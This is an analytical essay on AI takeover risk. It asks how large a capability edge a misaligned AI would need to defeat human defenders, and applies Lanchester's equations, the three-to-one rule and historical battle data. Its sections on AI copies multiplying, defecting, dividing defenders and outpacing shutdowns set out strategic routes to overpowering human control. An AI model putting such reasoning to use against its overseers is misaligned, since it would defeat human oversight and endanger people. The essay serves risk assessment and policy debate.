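# How large a capability edge would an AI need to overpower human defenders?

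## What it would mean for an AI to overpower human defenders

An artificial intelligence (AI) takeover is a hypothetical event in which a misaligned AI system, or many copies of one acting together, gains control that people cannot reverse. A misaligned system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Most writing on the subject is about whether such systems will arise and whether they would seek power. A separate question is how strong an AI would have to be to defeat people who resist it. Military analysts have long worked on a similar problem, using formulas that relate the size and quality of two forces to the outcome of a fight. Those formulas may help estimate the strength an AI would need.

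A misaligned AI need not be hostile. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) defines a misaligned agent as one whose reward function (the score it acts to maximise) contains no penalty for harming or disempowering people. Such an agent pursues only its task, and people matter to it only if they help or hinder that task. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) cites several experiments, published between 2022 and 2025, that have already found AI goals differing from what developers intended.

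### Why the size of the edge matters

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, separates the premise that an AI is capable of disempowering humanity from the premise that it tries to, but the second depends partly on the first. An AI with the same goals can behave well at one level of strength and attack at another. *AI can win a conflict against us* describes an AI whose aims stay fixed as its strength grows. It obeys when weak, makes deals near parity, and may try to seize control once it is sufficiently capable. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), explains that less capable systems have stronger incentives to cooperate because they have a harder time getting, keeping and using power. *Formal Analysis* expresses the same idea in a decision model, where the agent can choose to "Confront" and incur a one-time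 penalty for resources used and damage suffered.

The edge also matters if nobody fights, because each side's bargaining position depends on what would happen if bargaining failed. Mohseni models people and an AI dividing a fixed stock of resources. If the AI has no concern for people and no longer needs their labour, a deal that leaves people better off than before AI exists only if the damage they could do, as a fraction of the AI's full output, exceeds the share of resources they need to match their old standard of living. If that share is 20%, people who could destroy 30% of the AI's output can hold out for such a deal. If the AI then becomes ten times as productive and the damage people could do stays the same in absolute terms, that damage falls to 3% of its output and no such deal exists. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that this kind of leverage falls as AI improves, so the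 result depends on that assumption.

The size of the gap has recently become a policy question too. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the AI company OpenAI, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The proposal does not say where the first limit should be, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Setting that limit would require some account of how large a gap people can survive.

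### Two routes to defeat

The best-known account of how an AI might win is Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes. By defeat he means that people could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", which excludes subtler harms such as manipulation. He deliberately sets motive aside because he thinks that if a system could beat the combined forces of the world, that is reason enough to worry, even without knowing why it might try.

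One way an AI could overpower human defenders is through superior ability. Karnofsky takes this idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined an AI that improves its own design, hacks into software across the world, manipulates people, makes money quickly, plans better than any human and develops cheap weapons that can overpower armies. In a recent version of this view, *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect AI with human-level generality to be followed soon by AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, including military ones.

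The other route does not require superior ability. Karnofsky supposes an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, but nothing more. He estimates that its developer could run several hundred million copies on the computing power used to train it, equal to only 5–10% of the world's working-age population. His argument therefore depends on the copies multiplying. They earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each machine, until they rival humanity in number and wealth. They have no bodies, but they could recruit human allies and operate robots and weapons remotely.

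These routes depend on different quantities, so different evidence is relevant to each. Cases of small, skilled forces beating large ones are relevant to the first route, and evidence on how much numbers matter is relevant to the second.

Both also depend on whose side the other AI systems are on. A common objection to Karnofsky is that many companies and governments will have AI, so each will check the rest. He replies that this doesn't help if the AIs share goals that differ from ours and coordinate, because what counts is the total number and resources of AIs against those of humans. That reply counts every AI as an attacker. The defenders would be people together with the weapons, institutions and AI systems that still serve them, and the split between loyal and disloyal systems could matter more than the total. Suppose there are 300 million copies of similar ability. If 100 million turn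 against people, the loyal copies outnumber them two to one. If another 100 million defect, the attackers have the two-to-one majority. That shift of a third of the copies changes the ratio fourfold, because each defection both strengthens the attack and weakens the defence.

### Kinds of disempowerment

"Overpower" can mean several things, some of which require more strength than others. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes two kinds of power. Power *over* someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. Power *to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things. When one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other loses by definition. But one party can gain power *to* without anyone else losing. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and the patients gain too. Most arguments that AI will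 seek power concern power *to*, so a further step is needed to show that people would lose anything. Bales examines three ways they might.

*Domination* is illegitimate power over people. An AI might seek such power to direct human labour, or to stop people from switching it off or building a rival.

*Incapacitation* is the loss of people's ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter and social ties. An AI could cause it without seeking control, by taking the resources people live on.

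*Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. In one of Bales's examples, people control most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Those people might live well, and might never have fought the AI systems. Takeover in the sense of lasting, irreversible control is closest to this third kind, though it could also cause the other two.

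Bales finds that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful. He considers the case for expecting disempowerment fairly strong if AI systems are radically more capable than people and pursue unbounded goals over long periods and large scales. The case is notably weaker under weaker assumptions, and he regards the existing arguments for the stronger assumptions as speculative.

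Bales also gives a reason to doubt that the danger of domination simply rises with an AI's strength. An AI that is too weak cannot control people, while one that is strong enough may not need their labour or have reason to fear their anger. Domination by this path therefore requires an AI of intermediate strength, in a range Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, and he leaves open whether that zone exists. An AI that only wants the resources people use does not have to be in it.

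Even an AI inside the zone, with enough strength to win a war, may do better without one. War harms the winner too, and nations often lose less by trading for what others produce than by seizing it. People under attack would retaliate using their own AI, which could narrow the gap even if it were less sophisticated than the attacker's, and they might find allies among other AI systems. A military estimate covers whether an AI could succeed by force, so it doesn't show whether force would be the AI's best option.

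### What an edge consists of

Talk of an AI "ten times as capable" as people runs together at least five things that can vary separately.

- *Effectiveness per unit* is how much one AI copy, drone or soldier achieves in a given task. The *capability edge* is how far the AI side exceeds the defenders on this measure alone.
- *Numbers* are how many such units each side has.
- *Speed* is how quickly a side observes, decides and acts.
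- *Resources* are the money, computing power, factories and weapons that a side can draw on.
- *Starting position* is what a side already holds when the conflict begins, such as access to the other side's computers or command of its equipment.

Bales's reasons for thinking that AI might be well placed to take power fall under three of these headings: greater ability, greater numbers, and power that people hand over voluntarily. Speed is a separate heading because of how armies work. A guest interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez expects military AI to change command and control the most, since machines could coordinate faster and on a larger scale than a human hierarchy of squads, platoons and companies.

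We need to choose a unit for capability before we can say how large an edge an AI needs, as an invented example shows. An AI runs 100 copies against a company's network. Each copy takes a different, newly published software flaw and needs 12 hours to turn it into an attack, and half of the finished attacks would work if the flaw were still open. The company fixes every flaw after 10 hours, so all the attacks arrive too late. If "twice as capable" means that every finished attack would work, or that the AI runs 200 copies, the attacks are still too late. If it means twice the speed, the attacks are ready after 6 hours and 50 of them get in. Doubling the computing power could therefore produce zero or 50 successful attacks, depending on whether it goes to more copies or faster ones. If the AI already has an administrator's password, it can get in without using the flaws, so fixing them doesn't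 stop it.

If the company takes 14 hours to install its fixes, the order reverses. Fifty attacks now succeed before anything is doubled. Doubling the number of copies or their success rate raises that to 100, while doubling their speed adds none. The value of each component therefore depends on the defence it meets, and no single multiplier can represent all five.

The same problem arises with a real proposal. OpenAI proposes to set its limits by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but scores of this kind do not measure how many attacks succeed before the fix. The LessWrong contributor Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objects that Anthropic splits each word into more tokens, the chunks in which models read text, than OpenAI does. The score is an average per token. If two equally skilled models each have a total error of 700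 units on a passage, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens scores 0.70 and the one that splits it into 1,400 scores 0.50. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response from Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that the closely related measure of pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

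### Why look to military models

Military analysts face the same difficulty of comparing forces that differ in more than one respect, and have terms for it. A *force ratio* is the attacker's strength divided by the defender's. Measured in soldiers, 3,000 attackers against 1,000 defenders is a ratio of three to one. *Attrition* is the weakening of a force through losses during the fighting. The *defender's advantage* is the factor by which cover, position and preparation multiply the defender's effectiveness. If trenches make each of the 1,000 defenders twice as effective, they fight better than 1,000 soldiers in the open, but not necessarily as well as 2,000. Analysts use the mathematics of attrition to work out how many extra soldiers a given gain in effectiveness is worth.

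Analysts already use that mathematics to think about war with AI. RAND, an American research institute, applied it to a case from 1945, according to ScienceBlog's *Next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots*. Germany's Me 262 jet fighter was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D, but under one standard attrition model, three times as many P-51Ds would have been enough to offset that advantage. The RAND analysts suggest that nine to one is about the largest advantage in quality a side can get against a sophisticated opponent. If that limit applied to AI, the first of Karnofsky's routes would look much harder than the second. But the limit comes from contests between human industrial powers, and it would not hold in Bostrom's scenario.

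There are three doubts about applying force ratios from human war to AI. The first is that the ratios may be unreliable even for human war. Soldiers often learn that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength, but a rule of thumb can stay in manuals without predicting who wins. An estimate for AI that starts from such a rule can't be more reliable than the rule itself.

It is also unclear whether defenders would keep their usual advantage against an AI. Trenches and fortresses favour whoever holds them, but an AI already installed in companies and armies may start the conflict inside the defences, while people may hold the power supply. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) models a struggle between a pro-human movement and a movement to replace people with AI. Its formula leaves the question open, with a parameter that is positive if defenders have the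 advantage, negative if attackers do, and zero if neither does. The model also combines people, materials, public support and morale into a single "force strength", which simplifies the algebra but hides the differences between the five components above.

Finally, an AI might gain control without a battle, through institutions that people already rely on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes humans losing influence with no abrupt takeover, as AI replaces human labour and thought in the economy, culture and the state. Attrition models describe forces that destroy one another until one side gives way, so a force ratio is of little use for analysing a defeat in which neither side loses a unit.

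## Lanchester's equations: how numbers trade against effectiveness

The best-known equations for attrition come from Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer who used them in 1914 to describe combat between aircraft. A Russian, M. Osipov, independently published similar equations a year later. The equations give the kill rate (the speed at which one unit destroys enemy units) that a small force needs to beat a large one. This rate depends heavily on how the two sides fight.

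### Aimed fire and the square law

Suppose that A attackers fight D defenders in the open, where every unit can aim at every enemy. Each attacker destroys *a* defenders per day, and each defender destroys *d* attackers per day. Each side then loses units in proportion to the number of enemies firing at it:

dA/dt = −d·D

dD/dt = −a·A

The left-hand sides are the rates at which A and D change over time. The *d* on the right of the first line is the defenders' kill rate.

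To see who wins, compare aA² with dD². As the attackers take losses, aA² changes at the rate 2aA × (−d·D), which is −2ad·AD. As the defenders take losses, dD² changes at the rate 2dD × (−a·A), which is also −2ad·AD. Both quantities fall at the same speed, so the gap between them never changes:

aA² − dD² = constant

If the gap aA² − dD² is positive at the start, it stays positive. The attackers then can't be the side that reaches zero, because the gap would be negative if A were zero. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, calls aA² and dD² the "fighting strengths" of the two sides. Fighting strength is proportional to effectiveness and to the square of numbers, which is why this is called the square law.

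The sides break even when a/d = (D/A)². If 100 attackers face 1,000 defenders, each attacker needs 100 times a defender's kill rate. One factor of ten arises because each attacker has to destroy ten defenders, and the other because ten defenders are firing at it, which leaves it a tenth of the time. RAND used the same arithmetic to compare the Me 262 with the P-51D. By this arithmetic, a rule that attackers need three-to-one odds would imply that each defender is nine times as effective as an attacker.

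The outcome is very sensitive to the size of the edge near the break-even point of 100. With an edge of 200, the attackers destroy all 1,000 defenders and keep 71 of their 100. With an edge of 50, all the attackers die and 707 defenders survive. Overestimating or underestimating the edge by a factor of two can therefore lead to predicting a decisive win for the wrong side.

The ratio *a*/*d* depends on survival as well as hitting power, because an attacker that is harder to destroy lowers *d*. An AI force could reach a ratio of 100 by killing ten times as fast and being ten times as hard to kill.

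Some AI systems might fight on the defenders' side. MacKay shows that a mixed force has a fighting strength equal to the square of its total number times the average effectiveness of its members, provided enemy fire falls on all of them alike. If 900 people fight alongside 100 loyal AI systems, each ten times as effective as a person, the average effectiveness is 1.9, and 100 attackers now need 190 times a person's kill rate to match them. Counting each system as ten people would give a force of 1,900 and wrongly raise the requirement to 361. MacKay warns against this shortcut, which some military courses have taught, because it converts effectiveness into numbers and then squares it.

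### Unaimed fire, duels and the linear law

Now suppose neither side can see its targets. Each fires into an area where it believes the enemy to be, as artillery often does. If the enemy has twice as many units in that area, a shell is twice as likely to hit one. Losses therefore depend on both sides' numbers:

dA/dt = −d·A·D

dD/dt = −a·A·D

Here aA and dD both fall at the rate ad·AD, so aA − dD stays constant, which is called the linear law. The attackers break even when their kill rate is D/A times the defenders', so 100 attackers facing 1,000 defenders need only 10 times the defenders' kill rate.

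A series of duels gives the same result. If the terrain or the weapons allow only one-to-one fights, the surplus defenders have to wait. An attacker outnumbered ten to one must still beat ten opponents, but it fights them one at a time.

Which law applies depends partly on how easily each side finds targets. Das, Sati and Gupta (2026), in *Aggregate Combat Modeling Using High-Resolution Simulation*, use a formula that contains both laws. If each of *m* targets is visible with probability P, a shooter has something to aim at with probability 1 − (1 − P)^m. With ten targets and P at 0.5, that is 99.9%, so extra targets make no difference and the square law holds. With P at 0.01 it is about 10%, and doubling the targets nearly doubles the chance, as in the linear law. (If one side is hidden and the other exposed, a mixed version results, which analysts have used for guerrilla war.)

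MacKay points out that under unaimed fire, spreading a force over twice the area halves the enemy's effectiveness against it. The larger side should therefore seek an open fight in which everyone can shoot, while a smaller, more effective side should try to prevent one.

MacKay also describes a case where the square law doesn't hold for a small attacking force, even though both sides aim their fire. The defenders are so numerous that each attacker finds a target immediately, but they can't use their greater numbers to advantage. He therefore makes the attackers' losses proportional to the attackers' numbers alone. With 100 attackers, 1,000 defenders and an effectiveness edge of 100, the square law gives a draw. In MacKay's version, only about 7 defenders remain when half the attackers are gone. He claims only that the small force wins the early stages, because the ordinary aimed-fire equations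 have to take over late in the battle, when targets are no longer plentiful.

### Dividing the defenders

All this assumes that the defenders fight together. Suppose instead that they are in *n* equal parts and the attackers meet them one after another. Each part has D/n units, so beating it costs the attackers d(D/n)² of fighting strength. Beating all *n* parts costs n × d(D/n)², which is dD²/n. The required edge falls by a factor of *n*:

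a/d = (D/A)² / n

If 100 attackers can fight 1,000 defenders in ten equal groups, one group at a time, the per-unit effectiveness edge they need to break even drops from 100-fold to 10-fold. With a hundred groups of ten, they need no edge. In a smaller example from MacKay, a force with a threefold edge loses to an enemy twice its size, but wins with nearly 60% of its units left if it can split the enemy in half and fight each half in turn.

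An AI whose copies coordinate well, facing countries and companies that don't, could therefore need a much smaller capability edge than the head count implies. This requires the AI's whole force to fight each group of defenders in turn while the other groups stay out. If both sides split into ten matching battles fought at once, the required edge doesn't shrink. The reduction is also smaller when the groups are unequal in size. If one group holds half the defenders and nine small groups share the rest equally, the required edge is about 28, not 10.

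Being divided can also hurt the AI. If its 100 copies are split evenly among ten data centres, copies in different centres can't help each other, and all 1,000 defenders fight each centre in turn, the required edge rises from 100 to 1,000. Under the linear law, splitting either side makes no difference, because a side's total losses are the same whether it fights the whole enemy at once or a tenth at a time.

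### What the equations leave out

Lanchester assumed that each side's kill rate stays constant, that neither side reinforces or retreats, and that the battle continues until one side is gone. His square law also requires every unit to fight from the start.

Reinforcement is probably the assumption that matters most for an AI. Analysts model it by adding a term P for the rate of new arrivals, so that dA/dt = P − d·D. If an AI can start new copies as fast as defenders shut old ones down, A never falls, and the AI eventually wins as long as its kill rate is above zero. It is then limited by the hardware it controls, and its initial number of copies matters little. People can also recruit and build, so the outcome may depend on which side replaces losses faster.

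The assumption of constant kill rates is doubtful for a similar reason. Defenders who work out how an attack operates can block it, and the attacker's kill rate then drops suddenly. Retreat matters because a side that withdraws early keeps most of its force to fight later, and the equations rule this out.

The smooth equations also leave out luck. In a random version, the odds that the next unit to fall is a defender are a·A to d·D. Suppose one attacker with an edge of 8 faces two defenders. The square law predicts that the attacker will win, since it needs an edge of only 4. In the random version, it has an 8/10 chance of destroying the first defender before being hit, and then an 8/9 chance of destroying the second, so it wins 71% of the time. With an edge of 3, the square law predicts that it will lose, but it still wins 45% of the time. Luck matters less in larger battles. When 100 attackers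 face 1,000 defenders, the square law requires an edge of 100, and attackers with an edge of 120 win roughly nine times in ten.

Early luck also compounds under aimed fire, because the side that gets ahead suffers fewer losses afterwards. Brian McCue's book *Beyond Lanchester* emphasizes this effect. The Dupuy Institute, an American research group that compiled several of the main battle databases, reports on its *Lanchester Equations* page that McCue shows the end state predicted by the square law is one of the least likely outcomes.

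Missiles need another change, because defenders can shoot them down. W. P. Hughes's salvo model, published in 1995, replaces continuous fire with exchanges of missiles between warships. The number of ships lost is the number of accurate missiles fired, minus the number intercepted, divided by the hits needed to disable a ship. If ten ships fire four missiles each, ten defending ships stop three each, and two hits disable a ship, then ten missiles get through and five ships are lost. If each defending ship stops four, none is lost. If each stops three but the attackers double their fire to 80 missiles, 50 get through, which is five times as many as in the first case and enough to disable all ten ships. No fixed power of the force ratio describes this behaviour, because a small gain in firepower can have no effect while the defenders can intercept every missile, but can greatly increase losses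 once they cannot.

### Iwo Jima

Researchers have extended Lanchester's equations far more than they have tested them. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) mentions over 700 theoretical developments in about ninety years, none of them validated for complex land battles. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) likewise finds little empirical work on the basic idea that losses depend on force sizes.

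The main exception, and the usual evidence for the square law, is J. H. Engel's 1954 study of the American capture of Iwo Jima in February and March 1945. *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima* (Stymfal, 2022) repeated the study. The Americans landed 54,000 troops and then reinforcements of 6,000 and 13,000. Engel had records of American losses for every day, but for the Japanese he had only a starting strength of 21,500 and a final strength of about zero.

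Engel divided total Japanese losses by the sum of the American troops present on each of the 36 days to get a kill rate of 0.0106 Japanese soldiers per American per day. A similar calculation over 29 days gave 0.0544 Americans per Japanese soldier per day. He plotted the predicted number of American troops against the actual number and judged by eye that they matched. Stymfal measured the match and got an R² of 0.994, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

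On Engel's figures, each Japanese soldier was about five times as effective as each American, an advantage that includes the caves, bunkers and prepared mortars. If all 73,000 Americans had been present from the first day, the Japanese would have had to be about 11.5 times as effective to match them. The square law therefore gives the right winner, but it didn't predict the result, because Engel calculated the American kill rate from the loss of the whole garrison.

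The fit of 0.994 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because incompatible theories scored high too. Stymfal got 0.90 with the linear law and 0.94 with the logarithmic law, in which each side's losses depend only on its own numbers, as they might if disease were the main killer. Many intermediate versions scored above 0.99. The scores are high partly because Stymfal, like Engel, compared troop levels, which change slowly and jump when known reinforcements land. Japanese records are also missing, so each model could be fitted with whatever Japanese curve gave the best score.

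The fitted kill rates are a bigger problem than the scores for estimating an edge, because they depend on the law chosen beforehand. For the same battle, the square law gives the Japanese a fivefold edge, while the linear law makes the two sides nearly equal, with coefficients of 2.30 and 2.28 millionths.

Stymfal also calculated the kill rate separately for each day and found that it varied widely. It drifted downwards over the 36 days, though there was no clear trend in the first 29. Samz, in *Some Comments on Engel's “A Verification of Lanchester's Law”* (1972), found that revised data also fitted the equations closely. But as Stymfal says, Iwo Jima was an unusually good case for the theory, because it was a continuous fight to the death with no change of attacker. Even there, he notes, the front had no room for extra troops during the first four days, so adding them would not have increased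 the amount of fire.

### The Ardennes and Kursk

Researchers made better tests possible by compiling daily records for both sides of two other battles, Germany's Ardennes offensive in the winter of 1944–45 and the huge tank battle between German and Soviet forces at Kursk in July 1943.

To compare the laws, Jerome Bracken wrote a general equation in 1995. A side's losses equal a kill rate times the enemy's number raised to a power *p*, times its own number raised to a power *q*. The square law has p = 1 and q = 0, the linear law has both at 1, and the logarithmic law has p = 0 and q = 1. The break-even edge becomes:

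a/d = (D/A)^(1 + p − q)

For a side facing ten times its number, the three laws require edges of 100, 10 and 1.

Bracken counted a tank as 20 soldiers and an artillery piece as 40, fitted ten days of the Ardennes campaign, and concluded that the linear law fitted best. Fricker, in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998), used the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. His results favoured something closer to the logarithmic law. D. S. Hartley found a mixture of the logarithmic and linear laws. Hung, Yang and colleagues, in *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign* (2005), returned to the square law, adding terms for which side was attacking and when the attacker changed.

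Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, explain why the answers differ so much. Many versions of the equations fit the data from these battles about equally well, so small choices of method decide which one fits best. None of the three basic laws fitted particularly well or consistently beat the others.

The results for Kursk depended a good deal on which troops the analyst counted. Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, separated units that were fighting from those merely in the campaign. The table gives R² for each law, using Bracken's weights for Kursk and a similar weighted total for the Ardennes.

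| Battle and forces counted | Source | Fit measured on | Square | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iwo Jima, American troops | Stymfal | Troop levels | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Ardennes, weighted strength | Lucas and Turkes | Daily losses | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |
| Kursk, all combat units | Dinges | Daily losses | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Kursk, fighting units only | Dinges | Daily losses | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

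When Dinges also adjusted the weights, the linear law reached 0.62 for the fighting units. That is his best result for any basic law with one pair of kill rates for the whole battle, but it leaves more than a third of the variation in daily losses unexplained. It also requires knowing which units will fight on a given day, which a planner would not know in advance.

Lanchester's equations fit the Battle of Kursk better when it is split into phases. Lucas and Dinges, in *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations* (2004), divided it into four, such as the German assault on prepared defences and the later withdrawal. R² rose to about 0.8 for all three laws. But according to Pincombe and colleagues, simply using the average loss in each phase also gave 0.8, so the numbers on each side added nothing to the fit. *Fitting Heterogeneous Lanchester Models on the Kursk Campaign*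 (2019), which separates tank losses due to tanks from those due to artillery, also found a better fit with separate kill rates for each phase than with one set for the whole battle. Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, found that a single constant-rate square law failed for the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War as well.

The most direct evidence against the square law comes from Pincombe and colleagues. They found that the Soviets' share of the losses rose when they had more troops relative to the Germans, with a correlation of 0.70, whereas the square law implies that it should have fallen. Commanders may send more troops where they expect heavier losses, which would hide the real effect of numbers, but Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern.

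They also found that the tonnage of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day was almost unrelated to the number of German soldiers in the battle. Multiplying that tonnage by the number of Soviet soldiers gave a figure that correlated closely with Soviet losses (0.89). So the idea behind the linear law may be sound if we count shots rather than soldiers. For an AI, the equivalent of shots would be attacks launched, which could be far fewer than the copies running.

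### Fitting afterwards and predicting beforehand

The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine tests that used the institute's data, eight of them conducted independently of the institute. None established the square law, and none really established the linear law either. Hartley and Helmbold were more cautious and considered the square law neither proven nor disproved.

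For estimates made in advance, a more serious problem than poor fit is that all these analysts chose their coefficients after the battle, when they knew the losses. MacKay concludes from the wide spread of fitted values of *p* and *q* that such models are of little use for predicting a particular battle.

Dinges's results show how wide that spread is. He fitted Bracken's general equation to the fighting units at Kursk by two methods. A grid search gave p = 1.7 and q = 0.5, with an R² of 0.38, though Dinges calls these values suspect because the search ran into the limits of its allowed range. For a side outnumbered ten to one, the break-even formula then gives a required edge of 158. A regression on the same data gave p = 0.57 and q = 1.69, with an R² of 0.55. The required edge is then 0.75, which would mean that being outnumbered is an advantage. Hartley's average over a range of battles,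 which MacKay reports as p = 0.45 and q = 0.75, gives an edge of 5 at the same ratio. I would not put much weight on any of these figures, but together they show how poorly the battle data determine the exponent.

One recent study, *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), does forecast each side's strength, one day ahead, at Kursk and Iwo Jima. It uses the physics principle that systems follow the path that minimises a quantity called action. Every forecast came within 4% of the true strength. The ordinary square law did worse, and at Kursk its R² for daily losses was negative, meaning that the average daily loss would have been a better guess.

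But 4% of strength is an easy target. In Dinges's figures for all combat units, the Soviets lost less than 4% of their strength on 13 of 14 days, so a forecast of no losses would have met the target on those 13 days. On daily losses, which are a harder test, the new model's R² was about 0.98 for the Germans but only 0.24 to 0.37 for the Soviets.

The method also forecasts each side's strength from its own past strength. The version that uses the last two days assumes, in effect, that a side will lose the same fraction of its strength tomorrow as it lost today. This is good evidence that losses persist from one day to the next, but no evidence of how many extra soldiers a given edge can offset, because the forecast doesn't use the enemy's numbers or kill rate.

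A study by Das and colleagues, first published in 2007 and posted online in July 2026, compares a Lanchester model with a detailed simulation. They simulated a desert tank battle 500 times, with rules for sighting, aiming and hitting, and used the results to estimate kill rates for the Lanchester equations. Average attacker losses were 8.06 in the simulation and 7.23 in the Lanchester model, and average defender losses were 3.13 and 3.09. Das and colleagues report no significant difference at the 1% level, but the gap in attacker losses has a p-value of 0.013 and would be significant at the more usual 5% level.

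So the equations can summarise this simulation fairly well, at least when their kill rates come from it. The study does not test whether the simulation resembles a real battle. Even inside the simulation, the edge was hard to measure. Four standard statistical methods gave estimates from about 2.8 to 5.8 for the ratio of the two sides' kill rates.

*A Metamodel for Describing the Outcomes of the MANA Cellular Automaton* (Lauren, 2005) describes a simulation with different rules, in which simple soldiers move around a grid, are drawn towards some objects more than others, and shoot at any enemy in range. When Lauren changed the force ratio, the ratio of losses stayed near one, and any change in it went the opposite way from what the square law implies. Lanchester's equations don't include the soldiers' positions, and Lauren attributes the result to how the soldiers clustered and spread out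 as they moved.

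## The three-to-one rule and the record of battles

Lanchester's equations give a break-even ratio only if the kill rates are known, and tests on real battles left those rates very uncertain. Soldiers have a simpler guide in the three-to-one rule, under which an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. If the rule held across wars, it would directly measure the defender's advantage and provide a starting point for estimating the edge an AI would need.

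### Several rules with one name

The mildest version of the rule is planning advice that a commander who wants to be fairly sure of taking a position should gather three times the defender's strength in front of it. An attacker with less may still win, so this advice doesn't establish the ratio at which the two sides have even odds.

The US Army's Field Manual 6-0, a handbook for commanders and their staffs, contains a stronger version of the rule, which gives a defender outnumbered three to one a 50% chance of winning. Christopher Lawrence, who directs the Dupuy Institute, accepts the ratio as a rule of thumb with some value in *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule* (2019). In a later post, *Summation of Force Ratio Posts*, he rejects the claim about even odds and challenges the Army to produce evidence for it. The Dupuy Institute also points out that the manual doesn't specify whether planners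 should count troops or weapons. Biddle and Long, in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, find the same vagueness among academics, who often state the rule in units of "combat power" without explaining how to measure it.

Other versions of the rule are about losses, and their predictions for the same battle can differ by a factor of nine. Suppose 3,000 attackers fight 1,000 defenders, and the defenders lose 100. Under a 1958 Army manual, losses are inversely proportional to combat power, so the attackers should lose about 33. A 1967 manual has a rule for armoured forces that implies equal losses, or 100 each. In a version that RAND published in 1992, the two sides lose equal *fractions* of their forces, so the attackers should lose 300.

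The Dupuy Institute tested the RAND version on 98 division-level engagements with force ratios between 2.5 and 3.5. At those odds, the rule predicts that both sides lose about the same fraction of their force per day. The attacker's daily loss rate was between half and twice the defender's in only 19 engagements, and less than half in 71, so attackers usually did much better than the rule predicts. The main exceptions were armies fighting by Soviet doctrine, and Lawrence suspects that the rule reflects Soviet experience against a more effective German army. The test is somewhat unfair to RAND because its version applies only to prepared defences in mixed terrain, and Lawrence selected engagements by force ratio alone.

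### Origins and the NATO dispute

Nobody seems to know where the rule came from. Lawrence (2018), in *The 3-to-1 Rule in Recent History Books*, rules out the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz as its source and suggests it may have started in Germany. The Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900* traces it to the American Civil War. Clausewitz thought that even the most talented general would struggle to beat an enemy twice as strong, but he warned against reducing the art of war to a formula about numbers.

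Scholars disputed the rule in the 1980s. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued in 1982 that the Soviet Union and its allies could not win quickly in Central Europe. He reasoned that if attackers needed three-to-one odds wherever they tried to break through, NATO might hold even though it was outnumbered overall. Joshua Epstein, a military analyst, criticized Mearsheimer's reliance on the rule in the journal *International Security* in 1988 and 1989, and offered a dynamic model instead. Epstein cited the battle research of Trevor Dupuy, a retired colonel and the namesake of the Dupuy Institute. Mearsheimer questioned Dupuy's data, Dupuy defended it in the summer of 1989, and the editors then ended the exchange.

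The dispute continued elsewhere for some years, and White (2017), in *Mearsheimer's Folly*, still argues that Mearsheimer was clearly wrong about NATO's capability. The dispute left open whether the rule, even if true of a single attack, would be true of a war across all of Central Europe.

### From one sector to a whole theatre

In the RAND study *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, Davis (1995) answers this by assuming that the rule is exactly right locally and calculating what follows. He divides a theatre of war into sectors and applies Lanchester's square law in each. He defines break-even as the point where both sides lose equal fractions of their forces. When attackers outnumber defenders three to one, breaking even again requires each defender to kill at nine times the rate of each attacker.

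Now let the attacker concentrate on a few main sectors, while small forces elsewhere keep the other defenders occupied with little fighting. Nearly all losses occur in the main sectors, but each side measures them against its whole force. If F is the force ratio for the theatre and F_main is the ratio in the main sectors, the two sides lose equal fractions when:

F_main × F = 9

With no concentration, the two ratios are the same and both equal 3. With concentration, F_main rises and F can fall.

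How far it falls depends on how much of the front the attacker chooses. Suppose the defenders are evenly spread, and both sides hold the same fraction of their troops in reserve. If the main sectors make up a share *g* of the front, and the force ratio elsewhere is *r*, the theatre ratio is a weighted average:

F = g × F_main + (1 − g) × r

In Davis's nominal case, the attacker concentrates on 20% of the front and accepts an attacker-to-defender ratio of 2:3 elsewhere. The two equations then give a ratio of about 5.5 in the main sector. The attacker can break even with only about 1.6 times the defender's total strength across the theatre, although the defender has a ninefold advantage in kill rate everywhere.

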